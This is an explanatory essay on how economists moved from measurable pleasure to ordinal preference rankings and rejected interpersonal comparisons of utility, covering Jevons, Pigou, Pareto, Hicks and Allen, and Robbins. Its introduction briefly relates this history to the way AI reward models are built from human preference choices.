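# How preference satisfaction became the economists' standard of welfare, and what AI reward models took from it

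## What did economists mean by utility before the 1930s?

Utility is the economists' word for what a person gets out of the things they have, use or do. In the late nineteenth century, most economists who used the word meant an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. Between about 1890 and 1950, the profession largely gave up that meaning. Utility became a number that represents how a person ranks their options, many economists stopped comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and "better off" came to mean "higher on one's own scale of preferences". This history matters again because of how companies train AI systems. People pick the better of two AI outputs, and developers use those picks to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. They then train another model to score well. A score built from human choices looks a lot like a utility, so it is fair to ask, as economists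 asked about utility, whether it measures anything beyond those choices.

### Pleasure as a quantity

The older meaning goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce. Bentham defined utility as the property in an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and treated all those words as equivalent. He also thought pleasure could be quantified. For him, the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. A full calculation also includes its fecundity (the chance that more pleasure follows), its purity (the chance that pain does not follow) and its extent (the number of people it reaches). To judge an act, one adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains.

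The English economist William Stanley Jevons brought this scheme into price theory. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, Jevons (1871) kept intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and left fecundity, purity and extent to moral theory. Extent was the part of Bentham's sum that added up feelings across people, so without it the calculation covered only one person's feelings. Jevons multiplied a feeling's intensity by its duration to get its quantity, so two days of equal happiness were worth twice as much as one. Where the intensity varied, he drew it as a curve over time and took the area underneath. He counted pain as negative pleasure. In the preface, he described the whole project as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain".

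In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked what distribution of means and labour, and what quality and number of population, would yield the greatest possible happiness. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he asked readers to imagine a "hedonimeter", a perfect machine that would record the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The inspiration came from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation grows with stimulus. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he modelled individuals as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, and included each individual's capacity for pleasure in the function. The hedonimeter was only a thought experiment, but it shows that Edgeworth took utility to be a real quantity in the mind, which existed whether or not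 anyone had an instrument to measure it.

### Marginal utility

Jevons's most durable idea was diminishing marginal utility. He imagined dividing the food a person eats in a day into ten equal parts. Losing one part would cause little suffering, losing a second would be felt distinctly, and losing more would bring the person close to starvation. So each successive part, counting up from nothing, has less utility than the part before. The *total* utility of the food is the utility of all ten parts together, while its *marginal* utility, which Jevons called the "final degree of utility", is the utility of the last small addition, or of the next one. If u(x) is the total utility of a quantity x, marginal utility is the slope du/dx. The law of diminishing marginal utility states that this slope falls, sooner or later, as x grows. Jevons thought the law general, though he added that the desire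 for articles of taste, science or curiosity has hardly any limit.

The distinction explains an old puzzle about why people ordinarily put so little value on water when they can't live without it. Water's total utility is close to infinite, but people usually have so much that one more quart adds almost nothing, and what they will pay for that quart depends on what it adds. A drought raises the price because people have less water, so each additional quart adds more.

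Jevons, Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland built theories on the same foundation within a few years of each other. Jevons concluded that traders do best when the ratio between the marginal utilities of two goods equals the ratio at which the goods exchange (Moscati, 2005, *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*). If a buyer's last shilling spent on bread gives more pleasure than the last shilling spent on tea, the buyer gains by moving shillings from tea to bread until the two are equal. This condition depends only on the ratio of one person's own marginal utilities, so multiplying all of that person's utilities by five would not change what they buy.

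### Order and size

Utility can be ordinal or cardinal. Suppose three runners finish a race in 50, 51 and 60 seconds. Their places (first, second, third) are ordinal numbers, which give only their order, so an official could relabel them 1, 20 and 500 without losing any information. Their times are cardinal numbers, because the gaps between them also mean something. The gap between the second and third runners is nine times the gap between the first and second. Ordinal utility only ranks options, while cardinal utility also measures the gaps between them. Diminishing marginal utility is a claim about gaps, since it compares what the second loaf adds with what the first loaf added, so it requires cardinal utility.

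"Cardinal" is a later label that fits the early writers only loosely. Moscati's *Measuring Utility* (2018), as reviewed in Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, argues that Jevons's generation took measurement to mean counting units, as one counts feet in a length. That is a stronger idea than modern cardinal utility, which resembles the Celsius scale in that the sizes of differences can be compared, but the zero is arbitrary and "twice as much" has no meaning. Lenfant doubts that ideas about measurement alone explain what later happened to utility. The point about units still helps in understanding Jevons, who knew that he had no unit of utility.

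Jevons admitted that a unit of pleasure "is difficult even to conceive". But he argued that physicists cannot observe gravity directly either, and measure it by the swing of a pendulum. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and market price lists record its swings. He added that the theory rarely requires anyone to compare very different amounts of pleasure. It concerns the point at which a buyer stops buying, where a little more of the good would give exactly as much pleasure as the money it costs. A person can judge that equality without units. Moscati observes that Jevons nonetheless represented utility as a cardinal function.

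Jevons quoted with approval the psychologist Alexander Bain, who called it an "identical proposition" that the greater of two pleasures sways the action, because the action alone determines which pleasure is greater. If so, "people choose the greater pleasure" cannot be false, and pleasure adds nothing to the record of what people chose. Jevons also accepted Bentham's definition of utility, provided that the will of the person concerned was the sole criterion of what is useful. Since Jevons's evidence was already choice, a later economist could drop Bentham's vocabulary of pleasure without changing the evidence.

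### Marshall, Pigou and the measuring-rod of money

Alfred Marshall, who taught at Cambridge, wrote the leading English textbook of the period, *Principles of Economics* (Marshall, 1890). He held that economists measure the force of a motive, never the state of mind itself. They measure it by the most money a person will give up to secure a satisfaction, or the least that will induce a person to put up with a fatigue. Marshall described utility as "correlative to Desire or Want" and measured it by the price a person would pay. But in the first edition he used "utility" sometimes for the desire and sometimes for the pleasure that follows.

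Arthur Cecil Pigou, Marshall's successor, built on this the branch of economics that studies which policies make people better off. He had ethical ambitions for it, and declared in 1912 that "Welfare means the same thing as good" (quoted in Aldrich 2023, *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*). In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he asserted, "more or less dogmatically", that welfare consists of states of consciousness and perhaps their relations, and that it can be greater or less. Because welfare as a whole was too large a subject, he confined himself to *economic welfare*, the part that can be related to "the measuring-rod of money".

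Pigou accepted that economic welfare and total welfare do not always move together. A factory may raise output while damaging relations between employer and worker. He claimed only that, without specific evidence to the contrary, a cause that raises economic welfare probably raises total welfare too. On that basis, he argued that a community's economic welfare is likely to be greater the larger its national dividend (roughly, national income) and the larger the absolute share of it that goes to the poor.

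### The argument for redistribution

The case for a larger share to the poor, as Pigou made it, runs as follows.

1. People meet their more intense wants first, so each further pound of income goes to a less intense want and adds less satisfaction than the pound before it.
2. A rich person has already met the wants on which a poor person would spend the next pound.
3. The two have a similar temperament, so that equal incomes would give them roughly equal satisfaction.
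4. A pound that moves from the rich person to the poor one therefore adds more satisfaction than it takes away.
5. The transfer raises total satisfaction, provided that it does not shrink the national dividend.

Suppose everyone gets 10 units of satisfaction from the first £100 of yearly income, 8 from the second, and 6, 4 and 2 from the next three. A person with £500 has 30 units and a person with £100 has 10, for a total of 40. If £100 is transferred from the richer person to the poorer one, the richer person loses 2 units, the poorer one gains 8, and the total rises to 46.

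Pigou extended the result to a whole population in a footnote. Let f be the satisfaction that an income yields, A the average income of n people, and a₁, a₂ and so on the amounts by which individual incomes differ from it. Expanding f around the average gives

total satisfaction = n·f(A) + f′(A)·Σaᵢ + ½·f″(A)·Σaᵢ² + further terms.

The deviations add up to zero, so the second term vanishes. If marginal utility diminishes, f″ is negative and the third term is a loss that grows with the spread of incomes. If the further terms are small, less inequality means more satisfaction. Pigou conceded that they may not be small. The economist Hugh Dalton had shown that where many incomes lie far from the average, the argument gives only a weak probability that less inequality means more satisfaction.

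Pigou thought the figures for Britain left little room for doubt anyway. Just before the First World War, the richest ninth of the population received nearly half the national income. In four towns surveyed by the statistician Arthur Bowley, 13½ per cent of working-class households could not have afforded adequate subsistence however wisely they spent. Pigou also noticed that much of the pleasure of being rich comes from being richer than others, and a levy that falls on all rich people alike leaves that pleasure intact.

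The case for such a transfer depends mostly on the assumption of similar temperament. If the richer person in the invented figures got five times as much satisfaction from every pound, that person would lose 10 units by giving up the last £100, while the poorer person would still gain 8, so the transfer would *lower* the total. Edgeworth argued that if beings differ in their capacity for happiness, the greatest happiness need not require equality. Pigou granted that the gain would be "seriously doubtful" if the rich and the poor were two races with different mental constitutions, and that a person used to poverty may waste a sudden windfall. But he replied that a higher income, if it lasts, creates the capacity to enjoy it, especially in the generation that grows up with it, so that differences of taste between rich and poor cannot count against a lasting transfer.

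This argument is a good answer to people who said the poor would only spend the money on drink, but it does not show how to find out whether two people with the same income and upbringing get the same satisfaction from that income. Pigou assumed that they do, and Lionel Robbins attacked this assumption in 1932.

### Jevons's doubt

Jevons had raised the difficulty before Robbins, in the same 1871 book that treated pleasure as a quantity. He wrote that his theory never compares the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another, and he saw no means of doing so: "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". If one person were a thousand times more susceptible than another, and the ratio were the same for all their feelings, nobody would ever discover the difference. This is because the condition for a buyer's best purchase contains only ratios of one person's marginal utilities,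 so a person who feels everything a thousand times more strongly buys the same bread and the same tea. The market records that were supposed to serve as the pendulum therefore cannot reveal the difference that Pigou's argument depends on.

Jevons did not think this damaged economics, because each person making an exchange compares only their own motives. In his ethics, however, he accepted the happiness of mankind as the criterion of right and wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply that criterion without weighing one person's happiness against another's. He left such questions to a "higher calculus" that he did not supply.

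An economist can doubt that a science can make these comparisons and still accept that people make them. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, give the example of the English economist Philip Wicksteed. He shared Jevons's scepticism, but the people in his theory often compare their own wants with other people's without trouble. Edgeworth put such a comparison into a formula, in which a sympathetic trader maximises their own utility plus some fraction of the other party's.

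### Desire and satisfaction

Pigou wrote that, even for a single person, the money offered for a thing directly measures the intensity of the *desire* for it, not the *satisfaction* it will bring. English economists had blurred the two by using "utility" for both. The American economist Irving Fisher had already separated them in *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906). His example was an orchard, which a person may desire on the first of January though the pleasure it yields will arrive over years. Fisher called the intensity of desire "desirability", but Pigou preferred "desiredness" because "desirable" can suggest that a thing is worth wanting.

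Pigou held that if someone will pay twice as much for one thing as for another, we may infer that it will satisfy them twice as much only if the ratio between the two desires equals the ratio between the two satisfactions. These ratios can differ because people often misjudge how much something will satisfy them. They can also differ when people forecast correctly, and here Pigou cited the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who did not find that pleasures move the will in exact proportion to their size. Pigou still judged the practical harm to be small, because people want food and clothing as a means to satisfaction and desire them about as strongly as the satisfaction they expect. For most purposes, he thought, price would do as a rough measure of both desire and satisfaction.

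Pigou made one large exception, for the future. Nearly everybody prefers a pleasure now to an equal and equally certain pleasure later. Pigou argued that this is because our "telescopic faculty" is defective, so we see future pleasures on a reduced scale. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year will work for next year only if the effort yields 1.05 times as much satisfaction as it would today, and for a date ten years off only if it yields about 1.63 times as much. Such a person passes up larger satisfactions for smaller ones and enjoys less over a lifetime than they could have. Death further weakens the desire to invest for the distant future, because somebody else will enjoy the returns. Pigou blamed this weak desire to provide for the future for exhausted soils, overfished waters and good coal burned to cut an hour off the passage to New York, and he called government the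 trustee of unborn generations. But he did not want the state to weigh the present and the remote future equally, and he warned that forcing people to save might lead them to work less.

Peart (2000), in *Irrationality and intertemporal choice in early neoclassical thought*, finds that Jevons, Fisher, Marshall and Pigou all regarded part of the preference for the present as irrational. This charge makes sense only if satisfaction is distinct from desire, so that a person can get what they most want and still end up less satisfied than they could have been. Pigou held that view to the end of his career. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he still reserved the word "utility" for satisfactions, long after most theorists had come to use it for a preference ranking.

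The older welfare economics thus rested on three claims: utility is a mental state, it has a size, and an observer can compare its size between people. An economist could give up one and keep the others. Pigou's case for redistribution depends on all three, but Jevons's account of exchange involves no comparison between people. Because a buyer only has to know which of two purchases is better, economists could also question whether the theory of price required utility to have a size.

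## How did Pareto, Hicks and Allen do without measurable utility?

Between 1892 and 1934, economists worked out how much of price theory needs only a ranking of options.

### Directions without distances

In his 1892 doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices*, Fisher objected to Edgeworth's plan to build economics on the measurement of sensations, and called this use of psychology "inappropriate and vicious". He started instead from a single postulate, "Each individual acts as he desires", and from it defined one thing as having more utility for a person than another if the person prefers it.

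This definition gives an order but no ratios. Fisher compared the problem to the steepness of roads. People can agree on which of two roads is steeper without agreeing on what "twice as steep" means. A 20-degree road is exactly twice as steep as a 10-degree road when measured by angle, slightly less than twice as steep by sine, and slightly more by tangent.

Fisher first tried to measure the utility of one good by using a second good as a yardstick. A person who eats 100 loaves of bread a year might value the last loaf as much as some small quantity of oil. If the same person ate 150 loaves, with no change in their oil, the last loaf might be worth only half that quantity. Fisher would then call the 100th loaf twice as useful as the 150th. But the yardstick is reliable only if the utility of oil does not depend on how much bread the person has. If it does, measuring in oil and measuring in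 cloth can give different ratios. Fisher knew that many goods fail this condition. Butter, for example, is worth more to someone who has bread to put it on.

In the second half of the thesis, Fisher therefore dropped the condition, which meant giving up the ratios too. He used indifference curves instead. Edgeworth had invented these in 1881, but Fisher first saw Edgeworth's book three days after finishing this part of his own. In a diagram with the quantity of one good along the bottom and the quantity of another up the side, every point is a bundle of the two. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that a person finds equally good. The curves resemble the contour lines on a map of a hill, with better bundles higher up.

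Fisher imagined a person with $25 to spend on two goods, one at 25 cents and the other at 50 cents. The money buys 100 units of the first, 50 of the second, or any mixture on the straight line between those two points. The person does best where the line just touches the highest indifference curve it can reach. An economist can find that point by knowing which way the curves run, without knowing how much utility each one represents. Fisher pictured an arrow at each point of the diagram, at right angles to the curve and pointing in the direction in which utility rises fastest. Prices depend on the direction of the arrows but not on their length.

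He concluded that the theory of prices does not require comparisons of utility between people, comparisons of one person's marginal utility in different situations, a total utility, or a zero from which to count it.

### Pareto's index

Fisher had found that economists did not need the size of utility. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who taught at Lausanne, went further and proved that they could not recover it from what people choose. Around 1897, in *The New Theories of Economics*, he was still deriving market equilibrium from the hypothesis of decreasing marginal utility. Mornati's *Vilfredo Pareto* (2020) traces the change to a talk that Pareto prepared for a student association in December 1898. In it he still treated pleasure and pain as quantities, but he insisted that recognising a quantity is different from measuring it. People cannot state how much an exchange adds to their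 utility, but they do know whether it makes them better or worse off. So he replaced the utility function with a second, partly arbitrary function that rises and falls whenever utility does, which means that the best available bundle is the same under both.

Pareto also started from indifference curves, whereas Edgeworth had derived them from utility. He proposed drawing each curve by asking a person which combinations of two goods are equally good to them, without asking why. He described the result as a book in which each page lists combinations the person finds equally good, and the pages run from worse to better. Prices, income and other "obstacles" determine which combinations the person can have, and the person takes one from the best page within reach. The pages can be numbered in any way that gives better pages higher numbers.

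Pareto was optimistic in thinking that indifference curves came directly from experience. A purchase reveals only one point on one curve, and the rest of the book depends on people answering hypothetical questions accurately.

The general result, which Pareto stated in *Manual of Political Economy*, appeared in Italian in 1906 and in French in 1909. He left the proof to a mathematical appendix, and many readers missed its significance. The argument is short:

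1. Let u be a function that gives the utility of every bundle. Anyone who has u can read off the person's ranking, since the bundle with the higher number is the better one.
2. Let F be any increasing function, so that it always turns a larger number into a larger number, and define v = F(u).
3. Then v puts every pair of bundles in the same order as u does.
4. What a person picks from the bundles they can afford depends only on the order. So u and v predict the same choice at every set of prices and every income.
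5. No record of such choices, however long, can therefore favour u over v.

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, illustrated ordinal utility with five bundles, each better than the one before. An economist may number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The steps are equal in the first series, grow in the second and alternate between one and two in the third, yet all three series are ordinal utilities that describe the same behaviour.

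Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, gives the usual explanation of why economists welcomed the move from measurable utility to rankings, before challenging it. In the nineteenth century, looking into one's own mind counted as scientific observation. By the early twentieth it no longer did, and critics attacked economics for relying on a discredited psychology of pleasure. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky argued in 1915 that economics should be wholly independent of psychological assumptions. Rankings were easier to defend than pleasures, although the American economist Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even indifference theory still relied on utility.

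### The theory of demand, rebuilt

Pareto had worked out much of his theory before his discovery, and he never rebuilt it. John Hicks and Roy Allen, who both taught at the London School of Economics, set out to do so. Hicks wrote the first part of their article in words and diagrams, and Allen wrote the second in mathematics. They went through the main concepts of the older theory, identified those that depended on the size of utility, and looked for replacements.

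Hicks and Allen first dropped marginal utility, because if total utility has no definite size, neither does an addition to it. They replaced it with the *marginal rate of substitution*, the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a small unit of another. If two-thirds of a pear would exactly make up for the loss of one apple, the rate is two-thirds. They acknowledged that this is what the older language called the ratio of the two marginal utilities. They wanted a new name because the two halves of the ratio have "an almost irresistible tendency to wander apart", and economists would soon be discussing one marginal utility by itself again.

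The next step was to connect this rate with prices. If an apple costs 2 pence and a pear costs 3 pence, anyone can exchange one apple for two-thirds of a pear. A person who needs only half a pear to make up for losing an apple gains by trading apples for pears, and a person who needs a whole pear gains by trading pears for apples. Both keep gaining until the amount of pear they need to make up for an apple equals the two-thirds the market gives, at which point their marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices. Jevons had derived the same condition from marginal utilities, but this derivation uses only compensation and prices.

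Hicks and Allen also replaced diminishing marginal utility with the principle of *increasing marginal rate of substitution*. The more apples a person has already given up for pears, the more pears it takes to make up for the next apple. Textbooks now call the same property a diminishing rate because they measure it in the other direction. On the diagram, the indifference curves bend towards the corner where both quantities are zero.

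Hicks and Allen argued for the principle by considering what would happen if it failed. If each further apple given up needed *fewer* pears to replace it, a person whose rate of substitution equalled the price ratio could gain by trading a larger amount in either direction. That point would then be the worst on its stretch of the budget line instead of the best. The principle must therefore hold wherever people settle on a mixture of goods. Hicks and Allen also assumed that it holds everywhere, which they called "a serious assumption" that they would keep until significant facts counted against it.

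The new principle differs from the old law of diminishing marginal utility. Pareto at first also required that the number of pears needed to replace an apple rise when a person receives more pears without giving up any apples. This condition rules out inferior goods, which people buy less of as they grow richer, though it seems like a natural translation of the old law, since someone with plenty of pears should value each one less. Hicks and Allen dropped it because inferior goods are common.

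They could now also ask how fast the marginal rate of substitution rises, though believers in diminishing marginal utility had rarely dared to ask how fast it diminishes. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two goods divided by the percentage change in their marginal rate of substitution, along one indifference curve. Left and right shoes, an example of Fisher's, have an elasticity of zero because a person wants them only in pairs. Two brands of anthracite coal, his other example, have an elasticity close to infinite because buyers treat them as nearly the same.

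With this measure they split the effect of a price cut into two parts. If k is the share of income that a person spends on a good, then

price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution.

The price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent, and the income elasticity is the percentage by which they rise when income grows by one per cent. The first term reflects the extra money a price cut leaves the buyer to spend, and the second term reflects the buyer's switch from other goods to the cheaper one.

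Only the first term can be negative. Take a poor family that spends 60 per cent of its income on bread, with an income elasticity of −1 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The sum is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so a small fall in the price of bread leads the family to buy *less* bread and more of something better. Marshall had reported such a case and credited it to Robert Giffen. As Moscati points out, demand curves always slope downwards if each good has a diminishing marginal utility that is independent of the other goods. The new theory thus covered cases that the simplest form of the old one excluded, without treating utility as a measurable quantity.

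### One ranking, four utility functions

A small example shows which of the older ideas failed. A person ranks bundles of x apples and y pears, both positive amounts, by the product xy. With 24 pence and the same prices as before, the best purchase is 6 apples and 4 pears, whose product is 24. The same money would also buy 3 apples and 6 pears, or 9 apples and 2 pears, but both of those bundles have a product of only 18.

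The functions (xy)², log(xy) and −1/(xy) all rise whenever xy rises, so they rank all bundles in the same order. The numbers they assign to the bundles differ, and so do the gaps between those numbers.

| Utility function | Marginal utility of apples | As apples increase, it | More pears | Marginal rate of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | y | stays constant | raise it | y/x |
| (xy)² | 2xy² | rises | raise it | y/x |
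| log(xy) | 1/x | falls | leave it unchanged | y/x |
| −1/(xy) | 1/(x²y) | falls | lower it | y/x |

The last column is the same in every row because the marginal rate of substitution is a ratio of marginal utilities. Replacing u by F(u) multiplies the marginal utilities of apples and pears by the same number, F′(u), the slope of F, which then cancels. At 6 apples and 4 pears the rate is 4/6, or two-thirds, which is also the price ratio.

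The principle of increasing marginal rate of substitution also holds. If the person goes from 6 apples to 5, they need 0.8 of a pear to stay on the same indifference curve. Going from 5 apples to 4 takes another 1.2 pears, and going from 4 to 3 takes another 2. The compensation grows under all four functions, even under (xy)², where the marginal utility of apples rises with the number of apples.

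A person's choices between riskless options are equally consistent with diminishing, constant or increasing marginal utility of apples. Economists therefore can't use such choices to test the law of diminishing marginal utility, on which Jevons and Marshall had built the theory of demand.

The old test of complementary goods fails for the same reason. Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. In the table, apples and pears are complementary under xy, unrelated under log(xy) and competitive under −1/(xy). Allen gave the general formula in Hicks and Allen (1934), *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*. Write uₓ and u_y for the two marginal utilities and uₓ_y for the effect of one good on the marginal utility of the other. After the change from u to F(u), that effect becomes

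F′(u)·uₓ_y + F″(u)·uₓ·u_y.

The first term keeps its sign, but F″ can have either sign and any size, so the sum can be positive or negative. Pareto had proved that utility is indeterminate, yet he kept a test that requires it to be determinate.

Hicks and Allen replaced the definition of complements based on measurable utility with a test that needs at least three goods. If tea becomes cheaper, and someone takes away just enough of a tea drinker's income to leave them no better off than before, the drinker buys more tea. Milk complements tea if they also buy more milk and less of everything else, and competes with tea if they buy less milk. If there are only two goods, they can never be complements in this sense, because along an indifference curve more of one always means less of the other.

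The example also shows a weakness in Fisher's yardstick. His ratio depends on the assumption that the goods are independent, which choices alone cannot confirm. For a person with 4 pears, an apple at the margin is worth 4/6 of a pear when they have 6 apples and 4/12 when they have 12. By the rule Fisher used for bread and oil, the apple's marginal utility has halved. This agrees with log(xy), the one function in the table that treats the goods as independent. But if xy is the true measure of the person's pleasure, an apple gives as much pleasure as before, and a pear gives twice as much because there are more apples to go with it. The person's choices are the same either way.

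### When small trades do not fit together

The proof assumed a person who already had a complete ranking. Questions about small swaps reveal only the slopes of the indifference curves, and the economist has to join these into whole curves. This is always possible with two goods, but with three or more the answers may not fit together. A person might accept a long chain of small swaps, each of which leaves them no better and no worse off, and finish with more of every good than they had at the start. If they prefer more to less, the first and last bundles cannot be equally good, so no ranking fits the answers and not even an ordinal utility function exists. The *integrability conditions* are the restrictions on the rates of substitution that prevent this. Fisher saw the problem in 1892 and thought that a total utility probably did not exist for goods whose utilities depend on each other. The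 mathematician Vito Volterra raised it against Pareto's Manual in 1906, and Pareto accepted the criticism. Hicks thought that the conditions probably hold "as a general rule", but Allen wrote in the second part of their paper that they do not always, "or even usually", hold. Much of their theory of demand works without the conditions, but anyone who speaks of a person's *scale* of preferences assumes that they hold.

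### What the proof left open

Hicks and Allen praised Pareto for demonstrating the "immeasurability of utility", but he proved less than that. He showed that the theory of demand does not need measurable utility, because a ranking together with prices and incomes already determines what people buy. He also showed that nobody can recover a measurable utility from riskless choices, where people are certain to receive the bundle they choose. Neither result implies that satisfaction has no size. An official who recorded only the finishing order of a race cannot work out the runners' times, but the runners still had times, and someone else may have recorded them. Hicks and Allen were more careful when they introduced their number series, which they said were equally good "so far as the actual behaviour of any individual can possibly show". Other evidence might still settle the matter, and economists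 later measured a kind of utility from choices between risky prospects.

The proof also does not imply that the size of satisfaction is unimportant. Fisher had removed every comparison between people from the theory of prices, but he expected such comparisons to be useful in ethics. He suggested that statisticians start with food and manual labour, because people "are much alike in their digestion and fatigue". In a preface dated 1925, he said he would soon publish a first attempt to measure marginal utility from statistics, and discuss its use in deciding how steeply an income tax should rise with income.

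Edgeworth thought taxation was a reason to keep measurable utility, since the existing theory of public finance depended on it. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could build a more general theory without measurable utility and recover the old doctrines as a special case by adding "a particular ethical postulate".

Pigou's argument for redistribution would depend heavily on that postulate. In the earlier example, total satisfaction at incomes from £100 to £500 was 10, 18, 24, 28 and 30, and the transfer of £100 raised the two people's combined satisfaction by 6. Apart from choices involving risk, the totals 10, 22, 36, 52 and 70 are an equally good description of someone who simply prefers more income to less, but here each £100 adds more than the one before. With these numbers, the richer person loses 18 and the poorer one gains 12, so the same transfer lowers the sum by 6, even if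 the two people are exactly alike, as Pigou assumed. We cannot tell from their purchases which set of numbers is right.

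## Why did Robbins reject comparing one person's satisfaction with another's?

Pareto's proof concerned what one person's choices can reveal. Pigou's argument for redistribution also required comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Lionel Robbins, who held the chair of economics at the London School of Economics, argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that science could not make such comparisons. Two years later, his colleagues Hicks and Allen published their article on the theory of value, which his weekly seminar discussed.

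### Two disputes

Robbins began with the argument for redistribution, which he said most English economists accepted as axiomatic. Here he cited Edgeworth, for his work on taxation, and Edwin Cannan, who had used the argument to defend economists to Fabian socialists. He did not cite Pigou, who had given the fullest version of the argument and whom readers often suppose to be his target.

Robbins accepted that each person can rank the uses of their money, and that an economist can compare the order of one person's preferences with the order of another's. He thought the theory of exchange needed nothing more. Someone who buys a sixpenny loaf prefers it to whatever else sixpence would buy, and the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf. An economist can explain the sale without knowing whether the buyer gets more satisfaction from the bread than the baker gets from the money.

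Suppose two observers disagree about whether a person, A, prefers n to m or m to n at certain prices. They can ask A or, if they don't trust the answer, offer A the choice and watch. Robbins held that either test would settle the matter scientifically.

Suppose people disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Asking A and B wouldn't help, because each may claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and A and B can each look only into their own mind. Robbins allowed economists two kinds of evidence, observation and introspection, and he thought neither could settle this dispute. He concluded that any answer rests on a convention and "has no place in pure science".

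Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day. Western democracies assume for some purposes that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction, just as courts assume that people in similar situations are equally responsible for what they do. But other societies have not. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of an inferior caste. We could laugh at the visitor, or say that his view is hateful and leads to civil strife, but we could not show that he was wrong, "any more than we could show that we were right".

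By then Fisher had published the statistical method for measuring marginal utility that he had promised in 1925. He defended it by saying that philosophic doubt is proper but "the problems of life cannot and do not wait". Robbins replied that Fisher had solved the problem only by making a conventional assumption, and that pretending such an assumption is scientific helps nobody.

### From a larger total to "ought"

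Robbins also argued that proving a policy would raise total satisfaction would not show that anyone *ought* to adopt it. This would be true even if economists could compare satisfactions and everyone had the same capacity for satisfaction, because the proof would not establish that society has a duty to increase satisfaction.

Robbins applied the same reasoning to free markets. An economist may show that an allocation satisfies people's demands as fully as possible, but that does not make it desirable. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium", he wrote. He also would not call a tariff on wheat uneconomical merely because it made consumers poorer, if its purpose was to safeguard the food supply in wartime. His argument therefore supported leaving incomes as the market sets them no more than it supported redistribution, though people often remember it as an attack on redistribution.

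Economists could still tell people what they would have to give up to achieve their aims, and which of those aims conflict. Robbins imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He doubted that they could ever agree on whether lending at interest is moral, but he thought a majority, perhaps without Lenin, might at least agree on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate.

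This separation rests on the philosopher David Hume's rule that nobody can deduce an "ought" from premises that contain only "is". Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, objects that the rule does not support Robbins's conclusion that economics and ethics can only be placed side by side. An economist could add "we should try to maintain full employment" to a theory's premises and derive advice from it without breaking Hume's rule. Mongin borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden, that conclusions about hedgehogs cannot follow from premises that never mention hedgehogs, but zoologists can still include premises about hedgehogs in their theories.

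Robbins allowed economists to take a value as given and work out what follows from it, but he would not let them assert the value as part of their science. He needed a further premise to justify this refusal, and Mongin finds only a hint of one. When people disagree about ends, Robbins wrote, it is "a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. This comes close to emotivism, the theory that value judgments only express feelings or attitudes, so that reasoning cannot settle them. Mongin doubts that anyone can defend the theory. But Robbins does not need it for his narrower point that a forecast of total satisfaction gives no reason to act unless we also assume that total satisfaction matters.

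### What Robbins asked of economists

Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* documents that most of the reactions in economics journals were negative. Cannan asked whether economics professors really had to destroy demand for their teaching by alleging "that they do not know what better off means". Lindley Fraser warned that if economists stopped giving professional advice, they would leave practical questions to "demagogues and fanatics".

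Robbins protested that he had never asked economists to keep quiet. He had written in the *Essay* that a botanist who distinguishes botany from aesthetics may still have views on the layout of gardens, and that economists ought to think long and widely about ethics. But in the preface to the 1935 second edition, he reported that most of the public criticism had concerned comparisons of satisfaction between people, and that he was "still quite unconvinced".

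In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod raised the objection again, arguing that an economist who accepted Robbins's standard would be "completely stultified" as an adviser. Robbins replied that December in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997) that the practical differences between them were very slender. He recalled that he had started out as a utilitarian who thought economic policy should maximise total satisfaction. He gradually became convinced that comparing different people's satisfactions lay outside science, and he quoted Jevons's remark that every mind is inscrutable to every other. At first he found the implications "very hard to swallow", because economics as a science could then prescribe nothing. He accepted them after deciding that he had only noticed a normative element that economists had always used.

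Robbins still called his political attitude "provisional utilitarianism", and wrote that political calculations which do not treat people as if they were equal are usually "morally revolting". He asked only that economists who say a transfer from rich to poor raises social welfare state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He thought the assumption came from outside economics and that its justification was more ethical than scientific, but he agreed with Harrod that economists should make it and work out its implications.

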